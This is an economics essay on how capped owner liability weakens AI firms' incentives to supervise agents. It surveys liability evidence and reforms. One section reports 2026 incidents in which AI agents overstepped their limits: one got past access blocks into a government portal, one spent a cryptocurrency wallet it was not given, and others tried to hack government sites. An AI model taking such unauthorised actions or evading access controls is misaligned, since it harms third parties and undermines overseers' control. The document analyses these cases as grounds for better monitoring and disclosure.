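Both amounts are in millions of dollars. The number a determines how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger, so a lower value means more catastrophes. Any harm above $10 trillion counts as $10 trillion, which keeps the average finite.

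If a is 1, one accident in 50 does more than $500 million of damage, and one in 1,000 does more than $10 billion. The average harm is $148 million. The example firm's owners, who lose at most $500 million per accident, bear an average of $49 million of that, or about a third.

If a is 0.5, one accident in seven exceeds $500 million, and one in 1,000 reaches $10 trillion. The average harm is about $20 billion, and the owners bear an average of $131 million, less than 1% of it. If the limit on harm were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the average harm would rise to about $63 billion, but the owners would still expect to lose $131 million.

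The table gives the share of the average harm that owners with different stakes would bear. The largest stake is the low end of Anthropic's expected valuation in October 2026.

| Owners' stake | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 99% | 33% | 0.7% |
| $5 billion | over 99% | 49% | 2% |
| $50 billion | over 99% | 64% | 7% |
| $1.8 trillion | over 99% | 88% | 42% |

If a is 2, catastrophes are so rare that the cap hardly matters, even for the example firm. If a is 0.5, owners with a hundred times as much at stake would still ignore 93% of the harm.

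Nobody knows the right value of a for accidents caused by AI agents, and a short safety record isn't enough to determine it. Typical accidents are similar in size under either value, with a median of $20 million in damage if a is 1 and $40 million if a is 0.5. Even if a is 0.5, there is a 22% chance that a firm's first ten accidents would all stay below $500 million. So a firm could easily pay for ten accidents even though its owners bear less than 1% of the average harm.

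### How copying and speed make large accidents more likely

Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients and assigns a different employee to each. Each employee has a 1% chance per year of making a mistake that costs the client $10 million. The firm can expect about ten mistakes a year, or $100 million of harm. The total would exceed $500 million only if more than 50 employees made such mistakes in the same year, which is practically impossible if their mistakes are independent. Owners with $500 million at stake would therefore pay for essentially all the harm.

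Suppose the firm replaces the employees with 1,000 copies of one AI agent. The copies share a flaw with a 1% chance of showing up each year, and when it does, all 1,000 make the mistake. The expected harm is still $100 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm. The owners now expect to lose only $5 million a year, so the firm's incentive to prevent the mistake has fallen by 95%, although each client faces the same risk as before.

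Actual agents will usually fall between these cases. Copies that do different work may not all trigger the same flaw, and employees can share mistakes if they had the same bad training. Copying also makes repairs easier, since one correction can fix every copy.

Speed matters because damage can spread before anyone stops it. Suppose a fault immediately does $10 million of damage, which then grows at a continuous rate of 10% an hour. If people also have a 10% chance per hour of finding and stopping it, the final damage follows the formula above, with:

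a = rate at which people stop the damage ÷ rate at which it grows

Here a is 1. If faster agents make the damage grow at 20% an hour and supervision does not improve, a falls to 0.5. The average harm per accident then rises from $148 million to about $20 billion, while the owners' average loss rises from $49 million to $131 million. Finding faults twice as quickly would bring a back to 1, saving society nearly $20 billion per accident but the owners only $82 million.

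Damage eventually grows more slowly, because agents run out of systems they can reach. The example still shows why a firm should spend more on fast detection as its agents get faster. Automated monitors can also work quickly, so faster agents need not cause larger accidents if the firm pays for enough monitoring. But once the damage passes $500 million, the owners lose nothing more from another hour of delay.

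### The agent incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*, it got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. The agent did not access individuals' medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the government learned of the breach almost three months later and that OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter.

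By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June. Forlini describes one in which an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the agent expressed doubts about whether it had permission, then treated the funds as "effectively abandoned".

Other cases did little or no apparent damage. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that agents used public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that OpenAI found no sign the agents had compromised the commission's systems. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website.

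These reports don't give a dollar figure for the harm. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. As a rough guide, if 100 of them each spent $1 million on investigation and repairs, the total would be $100 million. That is a fifth of what the example firm's owners have at stake, and about 0.03% of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in March 2025. Either firm could pay in full, so the cap would not weaken its owners' incentive to prevent harm of this kind.

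Ordinary liability can work for such cases, but only if victims find out what happened and have a legal claim. All four cases that OpenAI published in October had happened in June, but OpenAI did not discover three of them until August or September. A developer whose incidents often stay hidden is a disappearing defendant, however rich it is. Better records and prompt disclosure would help with that, but raising the cap would not. OpenAI has a voluntary system for this, set out in September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

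The legal claim is uncertain too. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who must pay for damage by rogue agents or how careful AI companies have to be. It is often unclear whether the developer or the user is responsible. That question is simpler when an agent misbehaves during its developer's own training or testing, as in the wallet case, because no customer gave it the task.

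OpenAI responded with more supervision. Forlini reports that the company blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. On Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Sam Altman describes moving "a lot of compute" to safety research and new monitoring systems. OpenAI also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks.

These measures may well have cost more than any damages OpenAI would owe for the incidents. Incidents this small should not sway an owner who neglects a known danger because its losses are capped, so the response suggests that OpenAI had underestimated how its agents would behave. But the incidents also brought bad publicity and government pressure, which could have led OpenAI to spend more on supervision even if it had learned nothing new about the risk.

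## Checking the prediction against firms' behaviour

If the theory is right, owners with less to lose should take less care. Comparing rich and poor firms is a weak test of this, because poor firms may also be younger, worse managed or in a riskier trade. The best studies use cases where a court ruling, a state law or the date of a wedding changed how much someone could lose but little else.

### A ruling that protected parent companies

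A 1980 federal law known as Superfund makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened to pollution after the Supreme Court made it harder to collect this money from parent companies.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Bestfoods et al* (1998), the government wanted CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, to pay for cleaning up waste from a chemical plant. The plant had belonged to a subsidiary that no longer existed. A parent normally doesn't owe its subsidiary's debts, but the Superfund law also covers anyone who "operated" the site, and it doesn't define that term.

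Federal appeals courts, each of which covers several states, had read the word "operator" differently. In some regions, a parent was an operator if it had the power to control the subsidiary or took part in its daily business. In the others, a parent had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. A parent now counts as an operator only if it runs the polluting plant itself, for example when one of its own employees directs the work there. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting general policies are not enough.

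The ruling therefore reduced what parent companies could lose in the regions with broad tests, which included California and New York, but changed little in the other regions, which included Texas and Ohio. About half the plants in the study were in each group.

Akey and Appel used the reports on toxic chemicals that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data cover the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared the change in pollution at the affected plants with the change at the others, both among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals. They focused on waste released into the ground, which Superfund mostly deals with.

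| What the study measured | Change at affected plants relative to others |
|---|---|
| Toxic releases to the ground | up 5–9% |
| The same, where the parent's shares were publicly traded | up about 17% |
| Changes to the production process that reduce pollution | down about 16% |
| Better operating practices, such as record keeping | no clear change |
| Output and number of employees | no clear change |
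| Share of plants with a high-risk credit score | up about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.3% |
| Toxic releases to air and water | no clear change |
| Ground releases at plants with no parent company | no clear change |

Much of this fits the theory. If a local boom or a change in public attitudes had caused the increase, plants without a parent company should have polluted more too. Output stayed about the same, so the affected plants seem to have taken less care rather than produced more.

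The changes were also concentrated in subsidiaries with weak credit, the ones for which the ruling mattered, since a solvent subsidiary pays for its own clean-up whatever the law says about its parent. The effect was larger when the parent was close to financial distress and when its executives' pay rose with the volatility of its shares, as the comparison of shares with call options would suggest. But Akey and Appel warn that affected and unaffected plants within these smaller groups differed in other ways. They also acknowledge that other research on whether distressed firms gamble has had mixed results.

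The study has half a million records but only eleven court regions, so it contains far fewer independent comparisons than records. The result still held when Akey and Appel removed each region in turn.

### Did pollution actually rise?

A more serious problem is how the study measures pollution. About 85% of the records show no ground releases, while a few show enormous ones, so Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of one plus the pounds released. On that scale, a plant that goes from zero to 10 pounds has changed slightly more than a plant that goes from 100,000 pounds to a million. The 5–9% increase is measured on this scale, so it doesn't mean that plants released 5–9% more waste.

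Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that analyses of this kind can get the direction of an effect wrong. They reran one of the pollution regressions on the original data with a Poisson model, which estimates the percentage change in average pounds released. The estimated effect changed from an increase of about 5% to a decrease of about 5%.

The new estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 25%, so it neither shows that pollution fell nor rules out a 9% increase. When Cohn and colleagues left out the records with no pollution, they got an increase of about 13%, but this was also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Poisson model may not be the right choice either, as *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (2025) questions whether it should be the default for data with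 so many zeros.

In their own checks, Akey and Appel had found that adding 1,000 pounds instead of one before taking the logarithm made little difference, and that releases also rose among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling. But these checks still use logarithms, so they don't fully answer the criticism. The data may show that many plants with small releases increased them, but they don't establish that the total amount of toxic waste increased.

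### Why the drop in prevention is better evidence

The finding on prevention doesn't have this problem. For each chemical, the EPA asks whether the plant did anything that year to reduce the waste at its source. The answer is yes or no, so the analysis doesn't use the logarithm of a number that is usually zero. Cohn and colleagues did not retest this finding.

Plants reported improvements to their production process in about 5% of the records. One battery maker, for example, upgraded a conveyor so that it would stop jamming and losing cobalt. After the ruling, the share of records reporting such improvements fell by about 0.8 percentage points at the affected plants relative to the others, and by up to 1.8 points where the parent was publicly traded. Plants did not cut back on improvements to record keeping or maintenance schedules, which usually cost less.

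A firm whose owners have little at stake should behave roughly like the example firm, whose owners paid to review only the riskiest tenth of their agents' actions.

The affected plants started out doing more of this work, which is one reason for caution. In 1997 they reported process improvements for 7.7% of chemicals, compared with 6.1% at the other plants. Broader liability may well have made their parent companies more careful, consistent with the theory, but a group that starts unusually high can also fall back for unrelated reasons. The measure also counts improvements without accounting for each one's cost or the pollution it prevented.

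Investors seem to have expected the ruling to benefit parent companies. In the week or two after the Supreme Court heard arguments, shares of the parents with the most affected plants outperformed those of other parents by 0.8% to 1.5%. The two groups' shares did not move differently when the Court announced its decision. Akey and Appel suggest that investors had already guessed the outcome from the justices' questions. That is plausible, but a clear jump on the day of the decision would have been stronger evidence.

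### Bank shareholders who could lose twice

American banks provide a more direct test, because states once set different limits on what bank shareholders could lose. Before the Great Depression, most bank shareholders had *double liability*. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 lost the share and might also have to pay the bank's creditors up to $100 more. The rule applied to all national banks and, in 1930, to state banks in 34 states. In most other states, shareholders of state banks had ordinary limited liability.

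Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states with limited and double liability and found that banks took less risk under double liability. In the data, which run from 1892 to 1930, limited-liability states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during banking crises. Comparing whole states is difficult because they also differ in many other ways, such as how badly a farm slump hits them.

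In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) made a closer comparison by following about 4,200 state banks through the Depression and matching banks of similar size in neighbouring states within the same Federal Reserve district. They also used the national banks in each state, which had double liability everywhere, as a further check on local conditions.

Banks with limited liability got into trouble 29% more often. "Trouble" includes closing permanently or temporarily, selling to another bank, and having to raise new capital to replace losses. Permanent closures were 20% more common, and acquisitions 69% more common.

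The timing of the payment makes this a good test of incentives. If a law requires a bank to hold more capital, the bank may survive longer simply because it can absorb larger losses. Under double liability, the extra money arrives only after the bank has failed, so it can prevent failure only by changing how people behave beforehand.

The size of the effect can be compared very roughly with the model of care. Suppose that double liability doubled what owners could lose. Under the formula used for the example firm, banks with limited liability would get into trouble twice as often as banks with double liability. If risk were instead inversely proportional to spending on care, they would get into trouble about 41% more often. The observed figure of 29% is lower than both. This may be because a share could be worth more than its face value, in which case the extra payment less than doubled the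 owner's possible loss, and because the Depression also ruined some careful banks.

The main doubt is whether double liability changed the behaviour of owners or of depositors. Depositors had no federal insurance at the time, and double liability gave them some protection, so they had less reason to rush to withdraw their money. A run can cause a bank to fail even if its owners took no unusual risks.

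*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) gives this explanation some support. It compares New York, which had double liability, with New Jersey, which did not, and also uses national banks as a check. Between 1925 and 1929, banks under the two rules held similar amounts of cash and capital relative to their assets. During the Depression, deposits at the limited-liability banks fell by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months.

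Anderson and colleagues conclude that double liability makes a bank's owners more careful because they have more to lose. But it also gives depositors more protection, so they watch the bank less closely, which leaves it freer to take risks.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Aldunate and colleagues also found no sign that limited-liability banks borrowed more or held less cash in 1928. They think these banks may have made riskier loans, which borrowing and cash ratios don't reveal, or gambled after their first losses. They read the withdrawals as a sign that the banks were in worse health. Both explanations could be partly right, so the 29% probably reflects more than the owners' incentives.

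Other studies of double liability have had mixed results. Aldunate and colleagues cite a study by Calomiris and Wilson of about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933, which found that banks with limited liability had *less* volatile assets. Mitchener, using county-level data, found no significant link between shareholders' liability and bank closures. The newer comparison is larger and more carefully matched than most of these, so it deserves more weight, but the mixed results suggest that the effect is not large enough to show up everywhere.

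### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

In the nineteenth century, American states gave married women more control over their own property. Before these laws, a husband's creditors could claim much of his wife's property. A banker who married after the law changed could keep his wife's wealth out of their reach, while one who had married earlier could still lose it. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

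In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) used this difference to study banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Banks borrowed more, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans if their managers had married after such a law. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression that began in 1873.

Bankers who married later may also have been younger or less experienced, which weakens the comparison. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, and age alone wouldn't explain that.

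Risky lending can be useful if it pays for good projects that cautious bankers would refuse. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this benefit in a sample of about 1,000 manufacturers from the 1870 census. Steam power was expensive to install, and firms were more likely to have it in counties with more bank capital. Whether the local bank presidents had married before or after a change in the law made no difference. On this one measure, the additional risk did not help businesses adopt new technology.

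In this study, the people with less to lose ran the bank, so it tests something that the work on shareholders can't. That difference matters for a company like Anthropic, where the trustees who elect most of the board have no money at stake.

### Small firms, and a rich one that polluted anyway

In their 2002 study of hazardous waste, Alberini and Austin examined the reverse question, whether stricter liability reduces harm. Akey and Appel cite the study as finding that strict liability is associated with fewer environmental accidents. But as described earlier, it also found that smaller firms were associated with more releases in states with strict liability.

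These results are compatible. A rule that makes polluters pay should deter firms that have the money but have little effect on those that don't. It may also lead large firms to leave dangerous work to small ones, as Ringleb and Wiggins argued. But a firm's size is only a rough guide to what its owners can lose. States with a history of spills may also be more likely to adopt strict liability laws, which makes the effect of those laws harder to measure.

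Even a wealthy firm may not take care to prevent harm. Shapira and Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, examined internal documents from the chemical company DuPont, whose pollution eventually cost it around a billion dollars. They used the documents to rule out ignorance and bad governance as explanations. Given the likelihood of detection, polluting was the profitable choice for DuPont at the time, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

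DuPont could afford to pay the damages, so it was closer to a disappearing defendant than to a judgment-proof one. Shapira and Zingales studied only one company, which attracted attention because things went badly, so the case can't show how common such decisions are.

### How much of this applies to AI-run firms

There are reports of rushed safety testing and of misbehaving agents at AI companies, but apparently no published study compares AI firms whose owners have different amounts at stake and measures how carefully each supervises its agents. The case for expecting the cap on owners' losses to matter at these firms rests on theory and on evidence from other industries.

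The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI-run firms. The more careful comparisons mostly find less caution where someone had less to lose, even though the studies range from factories to banks and cover different centuries and kinds of liability. The Bestfoods results also suggest that the effect is strongest in weakly financed subsidiaries. An AI-run firm with few assets resembles these subsidiaries more than it resembles Alphabet or Microsoft.

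The bank studies may understate the problem for bystanders. Depositors are voluntary creditors who can withdraw their money if they think their bank is taking too much risk. This puts some pressure on a bank even when its owners have little to lose, but bystanders have no such power over an AI-run firm.

Existing regulation could also have reduced the measured effects. Another federal law controlled how operating factories disposed of toxic waste, and it still applied after the Bestfoods ruling. The government also supervised the banks. An AI-run firm with fewer rules to follow might respond more strongly to a change in what its owners can lose.

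The sizes of the effects are much less useful, because the studies mostly measure how firms handle ordinary waste and ordinary loans. Neither a 5–9% rise in releases nor a 29% rise in bank trouble can be scaled up to a $10 billion accident. The average Superfund clean-up cost $43 million, less than a tenth of what the example firm's owners have at stake. A few claims were far larger, including one of $4.8 billion against the chemical company Lyondell, which went bankrupt and paid only a fraction of it.

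The legal changes were also modest. Double liability added at most the face value of a share to what its owner could lose, while the example firm's owners would need to have twenty times their present stake at risk to face the whole of a $10 billion loss.

There is also no reason to expect the finding on output to carry over to AI-run firms. Akey and Appel think production stayed the same because the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution often don't depend on how much a factory makes. An AI-run firm can start another thousand agents within hours, and each one adds to the risk. If its owners had less to lose, it might well run more agents and supervise them less.

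Factory managers also had decades of experience with their waste, and bankers had seen loans go bad, so the overconfidence that Trout sees in AI start-ups was probably less of a problem in these older industries.

Waiting for accidents would be a terrible way to test the prediction. Suppose a hundred firms like the example firm each have a 4% yearly risk of a $10 billion accident, and a hundred others have the efficient risk of 0.2%. After one year, the first group would have had about four accidents and the second most likely none, so the difference would probably be visible. But the four accidents would have done $40 billion of damage.

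Measuring care directly, as the EPA does when it asks factories about pollution prevention, would be better. AI firms would report how many risky actions a person or a monitor checks, how quickly the firm can stop all its agents, and how much of its clients' data it backs up. These reports would have to be compulsory. The EPA can fine a factory for a false report but not for reporting high emissions, so it doesn't directly penalize honesty. Under a voluntary system like OpenAI's, a developer that looks hard for misbehaving agents and publishes what it finds can easily appear more careless than one that doesn't look.

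## Deciding whether to make shareholders, lenders and executives pay

When a firm can't pay for the harm it might cause, the law can make someone behind the firm pay instead. This *extended liability* prevents accidents only if it falls on someone who has money, can influence how careful the firm is, and is within reach of a court. Shareholders are the obvious candidates, because they collect the profits.

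### The case for protecting shareholders

When Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) defend limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, they have in mind a large company whose shareholders supply the money and leave the decisions to managers.

Shareholders who can lose only what they invested don't need to watch the managers closely. They can also ignore one another's wealth, whereas under unlimited liability each would want to know whether the others could help pay the company's debts. A share is worth the same to a rich buyer as to a poor one, so it has a single market price and is easy to sell. Easy trading also disciplines managers, since an outsider can buy a badly run company and replace its managers.

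Limited liability also makes it safe to own small stakes in many companies. Without it, any one of them could cost an investor everything, so each additional company would add to the danger. Investors would hold shares in only a few companies and would want managers to avoid risky projects, including some worth pursuing.

Easterbrook and Fischel also point out that limited liability has survived even though lenders can easily contract around it. Banks often make the owners of small companies guarantee loans personally, but they rarely ask this of a large company's shareholders, so the rule presumably suits both sides. That is good evidence about lenders but not about accident victims, who never get to ask for a guarantee. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that victims bear an uncompensated risk, but expect it to stay small because firms have their own reasons to insure. The example firm's owners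 have no such reason, since full cover would cost them about $60 million more than going without.

### What each shareholder would owe

Hansmann and Kraakman answer that most of the trouble comes from *joint and several liability*, which lets victims collect the whole shortfall from any shareholder. Under *pro rata liability*, each shareholder owes only a part of it, in proportion to the shares they hold.

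Suppose a rich investor owns 5% of a hotel company, two hoteliers with no other money own the rest, and a fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. The investor could owe the full $200 million under joint and several liability, but only $10 million under pro rata liability. Under the pro rata rule, nobody needs to investigate the other shareholders' wealth, because it doesn't affect what anyone else owes. A share is also worth nearly the same to every buyer.

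After the $10 billion accident, the example firm's shareholders would owe the $9.5 billion the firm couldn't pay. A shareholder with 5% of the firm would lose shares worth $25 million and owe another $475 million. Someone with $1,000 of shares would owe another $19,000. If all the shareholders could pay, they would have the full $10 billion at stake and, under strict liability, would spend the efficient $78.2 million on care.

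Investors might still buy shares if they had unlimited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that nearly every adult already accepts unlimited liability by driving a car. They also thought that even a catastrophe was unlikely to cost shareholders more than about five times what a public company was worth. On that assumption, an investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose about $25,000, a painful but not ruinous amount.

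The example firm's accident costs twenty times what the firm is worth, so the same investor would lose the whole $100,000. A $10 trillion accident would cost shareholders $20,000 for every dollar of shares. Spreading money across many companies would not protect investors from a bill that large, so Easterbrook and Fischel's objection is much stronger for a small firm that could do enormous damage. Hansmann and Kraakman would probably reply that investors should avoid such a firm. In their view, a venture that can find neither insurance nor willing investors may well cost society more than it is worth.

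### Whether shareholders can make managers careful

Few shareholders of a public company have any say in how it treats its agents, but Hansmann and Kraakman expect that making them pay for disasters would still influence managers. A dangerous company's shares would fall, and managers care about the share price. Hansmann and Kraakman add that anyone who thinks managers ignore shareholders' losses should also object to making the company itself pay damages, because shareholders bear that cost too.

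Che and Spier reach a different conclusion about a founder who raises money from passive investors. Investors who might have to pay for accidents will demand a larger share of the company. The founder keeps a smaller share, has less to lose, and takes less care. In their model, making the founder personally liable helps, but making outside investors liable helps only if they have enough control over what the founder does.

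Pro rata liability looks most useful where the shareholder is a parent company, because a parent has both money and control. Hansmann and Kraakman expected it to fall mainly on parents and on the owners of private companies. They would still apply it to public companies, because otherwise a parent could escape it by selling 5% of a subsidiary to the public.

### Finding the shareholders and collecting the money

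Shareholders could try to avoid liability by selling their shares. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owns the shares when victims file their claims, or when managers learn that claims are very likely, if that happens first. Later buyers would owe nothing for that accident, so trading could continue. But shareholders who sold before anyone discovered the harm would escape liability. This matters for AI agents because a developer may take months to notice the harm an agent has caused.

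The law professor Joseph Grundfest raised the more basic objection that shares in dangerous companies would end up with people whom American courts can't make pay. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, reply that if small shareholders owe too little to be worth suing one by one, a federal law could send all the claims to one court and charge the cost of collection to anyone who refuses to pay. They add that if a company replaces most of its shares with bonds that behave like shares, courts could treat the bonds as shares.

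They admit that foreign shareholders are the hardest case, because a foreign court may refuse to enforce the debt. They suggest that in risky industries, at least 60% of shareholders should be people or institutions that American courts can reach. The 60% is a guess, as they acknowledge, but it might be enough. If victims of the example firm could collect from 60% of its shareholders, the owners' combined stake would be $6.2 billion. Managers who weighed every shareholder's losses equally would then spend $68.7 million on care, and the accident risk would be about 0.3%.

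An owner could also sell the whole business to someone with little else to lose. In 1990 a Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for a fee of at least 20 cents a barrel. To keep his assets away from American courts, he planned to sell everything he had in the United States and move his family to Switzerland.

Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that many people could do this. The buyer must be rich enough to buy the business but have little money outside it, must be able to run it, and must not mind going bankrupt. A chemical plant needs expensive, specialised equipment that is poor security for a loan, so the buyer would have to put up much of the money personally.

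This reply is weaker for AI because a firm that rents its computers and its model needs little money to start, so far more people could own one. Hansmann and Kraakman's other remedy for such industries is to make the firm's business partners liable as well. An oil company, for example, would be liable for spills from the small tanker firms that carry its oil. For the example firm, the liable partner would be the developer whose model it uses, or the clients who hire it.

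### Making the person in control pay

In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) proposes a federal law that would hold whoever controls a company liable for its torts, whether or not they own shares in it. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. Whoever was in control when the wrongful act took place would stay liable even after selling the company. Controllers anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts, and those who did not pay a judgment could no longer do business in the United States.

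This avoids Che and Spier's objection, because passive investors would owe nothing. It might also apply to founders who keep most of a company's votes but own only a small part of it. But if the example firm's founder had no money outside the firm, the victims would recover no more than they do now.

Individual American states have little reason to pass such laws. Verstein argues that they compete for companies' registration fees and so gain from protecting shareholders, while victims bear much of the loss. Verstein proposes holding states responsible for the companies they register.

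### When shareholders did have to pay

American Express was a joint stock company whose shareholders had pro rata unlimited liability until 1965. Grossman (1995), in *The Market for Shares of Companies with Unlimited Liability*, found that a varied group of investors traded its shares regularly during the 1950s, and that market participants did not consider the shares especially risky.

Weinstein (2008), in *Don't Buy Shares without It*, found that American Express's switch to limited liability did little to the value of its shares, though it made them less risky. The switch came soon after a fraud. A subsidiary had certified that storage tanks in New Jersey held more than 850 million pounds of edible oil, when they held mostly water. The resulting claims were larger than the market value of American Express's shares, which gave shareholders good reason to worry. Some investment funds sold,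 but others bought more. The company eventually settled for $32 million after tax.

California made shareholders liable in proportion to their shares until 1931. Weinstein (2000), in *Limited Liability in California*, found that ending the rule had little effect on the share prices of public companies, and found at best weak evidence that it led people to form more companies.

Both cases count against the claim that a stock market needs limited liability, but they are less informative about accidents. Lawsuits large enough to bankrupt a big company were almost unknown in California at the time, and most of the debts shareholders might have had to pay were owed to lenders and suppliers, who could adjust their prices when the rule changed. American Express was a single company, and its own change also freed it from other legal handicaps.

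The double liability of bank shareholders is better evidence on whether creditors can collect from shareholders. Weinstein cites research showing that creditors of failed banks recovered significant sums from the banks' shareholders. But those shareholders owed at most the face value of their shares, far less than nineteen times what they had invested.

### When courts disregard the company

Courts already make shareholders pay in some cases, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. The tests vary by state, but judges usually ask whether the owner treated the company as separate, for example by keeping proper records and not mixing its money with their own. They also ask whether protecting the owner would allow a fraud or similar injustice. Having too little money in the company counts against an owner but is often not enough to make them liable, as in the New York taxi case.

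Easterbrook and Fischel write that piercing the corporate veil, like lightning, is "rare, severe, and unprincipled". But they think the courts' decisions make rough economic sense as attempts to weigh the benefits of limited liability against the danger of excessive risk.

The possibility that a court will pierce the corporate veil doesn't increase what shareholders could lose at the largest AI developers that are publicly traded. Weinstein reports that Robert Thompson, in a 1991 survey of court decisions, found no case in which a court had held shareholders of a publicly traded company liable for its debts. A small AI firm's parent company runs some risk of being held liable, but it can reduce that risk by keeping tidy accounts, which doesn't make the agents safer. An assessor should therefore not add the parent's wealth to the owners' stake merely because a court might pierce the veil.

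Companies might find ways around a clearer rule. Hansmann and Kraakman discuss a proposal to make shareholders liable in companies with 25 or fewer shareholders, and predict that it would lead many companies to have 26.

### Why making lenders pay can backfire

Banks have money and are easy to sue, and they can refuse a loan or attach conditions to it. Hansmann and Kraakman noted in 1991 that American courts had sometimes made lenders pay for cleaning up toxic waste.

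The economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that making lenders pay for accidents can make accidents more likely. As Che and Spier explain the result, a lender that might have to pay for an accident charges more interest. The borrower then has less left to lose, so it takes less care.

Their example of the taxi owner with a $300 loan shows the size of the effect. Taking care costs the owner $18 and cuts the risk of a $1,000 accident from 20% to 10%. The table compares full lender liability with the two earlier rules, assuming the lender expects the owner to be careful.

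| Rule | Lender demands | Owner can lose | Care saves the owner | Victims collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender collects before victims | $300 | $200 | $20 | $200 |
| Victims collect before lender | $333 | $167 | $16.70 | $500 |
| Lender pays the whole shortfall | $389 | $111 | $11.10 | $1,000 |

The owner takes care only under the first rule. Under the third, the lender would foresee that the owner won't take care and plan for a 20% risk, so it would demand $500, which is all the business will be worth. Full lender liability compensates the victims best but does the least to prevent the accident.

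Pitchford concluded that lenders should be liable for only part of the harm. In 1997 Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont reached a similar conclusion, because a lender can't fully control what its borrower does. Che and Spier add that some of Pitchford's main results no longer hold once lenders have more ways to control the borrower. If a lender could charge less after a safe year and more after an accident, even full liability might work well.

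Suppose the example firm asks a bank for $100 million to buy equipment, and the bank would be liable for any damages the firm couldn't pay. The firm would have $600 million in assets, so the bank could owe $9.4 billion. If the bank could make sure the firm spent $78.2 million on care, it could make the loan in return for a repayment of about $119 million. If it couldn't, it would have to allow for a 4% risk and demand about $496 million. That would leave the owners with $104 million to lose, too little for them to spend anything on care. The risk would then be 10%, and the bank would refuse the loan because it would need a repayment of $1.16 billion, nearly twice what the firm owns.

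A lender's refusal may be a good result if the firm is too dangerous to exist. But refusals would also stop safe firms that can't prove they are safe, and would have no effect on firms that don't borrow.

### Paying victims before lenders

A milder reform would let accident victims collect before secured lenders, without making lenders pay anything extra. This would remove the owners' reason to borrow against the firm and take out the cash.

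Under today's rules, borrowing $400 million and paying it out to the example firm's owners cuts their expected cost from $38.3 million to $10 million. If victims collected first, the lender would lose everything in an accident, so with a 10% risk of one, it would demand about $444 million in repayment. The owners' expected cost would then be $50 million, so they would do better not to borrow.

The drawback is that the owner of a business that really needs a loan takes less care, as the second row of the taxi table shows. Che and Spier's limit, which lets lenders collect first only up to the amount the business needs, avoids this. A court or regulator doesn't have to get the limit exactly right. In their model, any limit above zero and below the amount needed still works better than always paying victims before lenders. Both rules also work better in the model than full lender liability when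 the harm could exceed everything the business has.

Hansmann and Kraakman would instead pay all lenders and suppliers before victims, because victims could collect from shareholders under their proposal. Small suppliers are badly placed to judge the risk of an accident, and they would lend on better terms if they didn't have to judge it.

Victims of the example firm could share only $500 million, no matter who collects first. Changing that order can stop owners from reducing the sum but can't increase it.

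### Executives

An executive can't pay for a $10 billion accident either. But executives decide how much of the owners' money to spend on care, so a much smaller penalty on them can change what the firm does.

Suppose the example firm's chief executive owns 1% of its shares, worth $5 million, and has $15 million in other assets. Each dollar the firm spends on care costs the executive one cent. If an accident meant losing the shares and paying a $15 million fine, the executive would have $20 million at stake. An owner of the whole firm with $2 billion at stake would face the same trade-off. The executive would have the firm spend $46.1 million on care, and the accident risk would fall from 4% to 1%.

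The owners would not like this, since they prefer to spend $18.3 million. They could promise to repay an executive's fine or buy insurance against it, so the law would have to forbid both. They could also hire a manager with few assets, who, Hansmann and Kraakman warn, might accept a very high salary to run a very dangerous firm. Other managers might resign, or spend far too much on safety. An executive who owned no shares would have little reason to stop spending, having a fine to fear and bearing none of the cost of care.

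Prison can deter people who have no money, and neither the firm nor an insurer can serve the sentence for them, but it does not compensate victims. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that criminal penalties may be necessary for serious offences that are hard to detect, but consider them far too costly to replace the company's ordinary liability.

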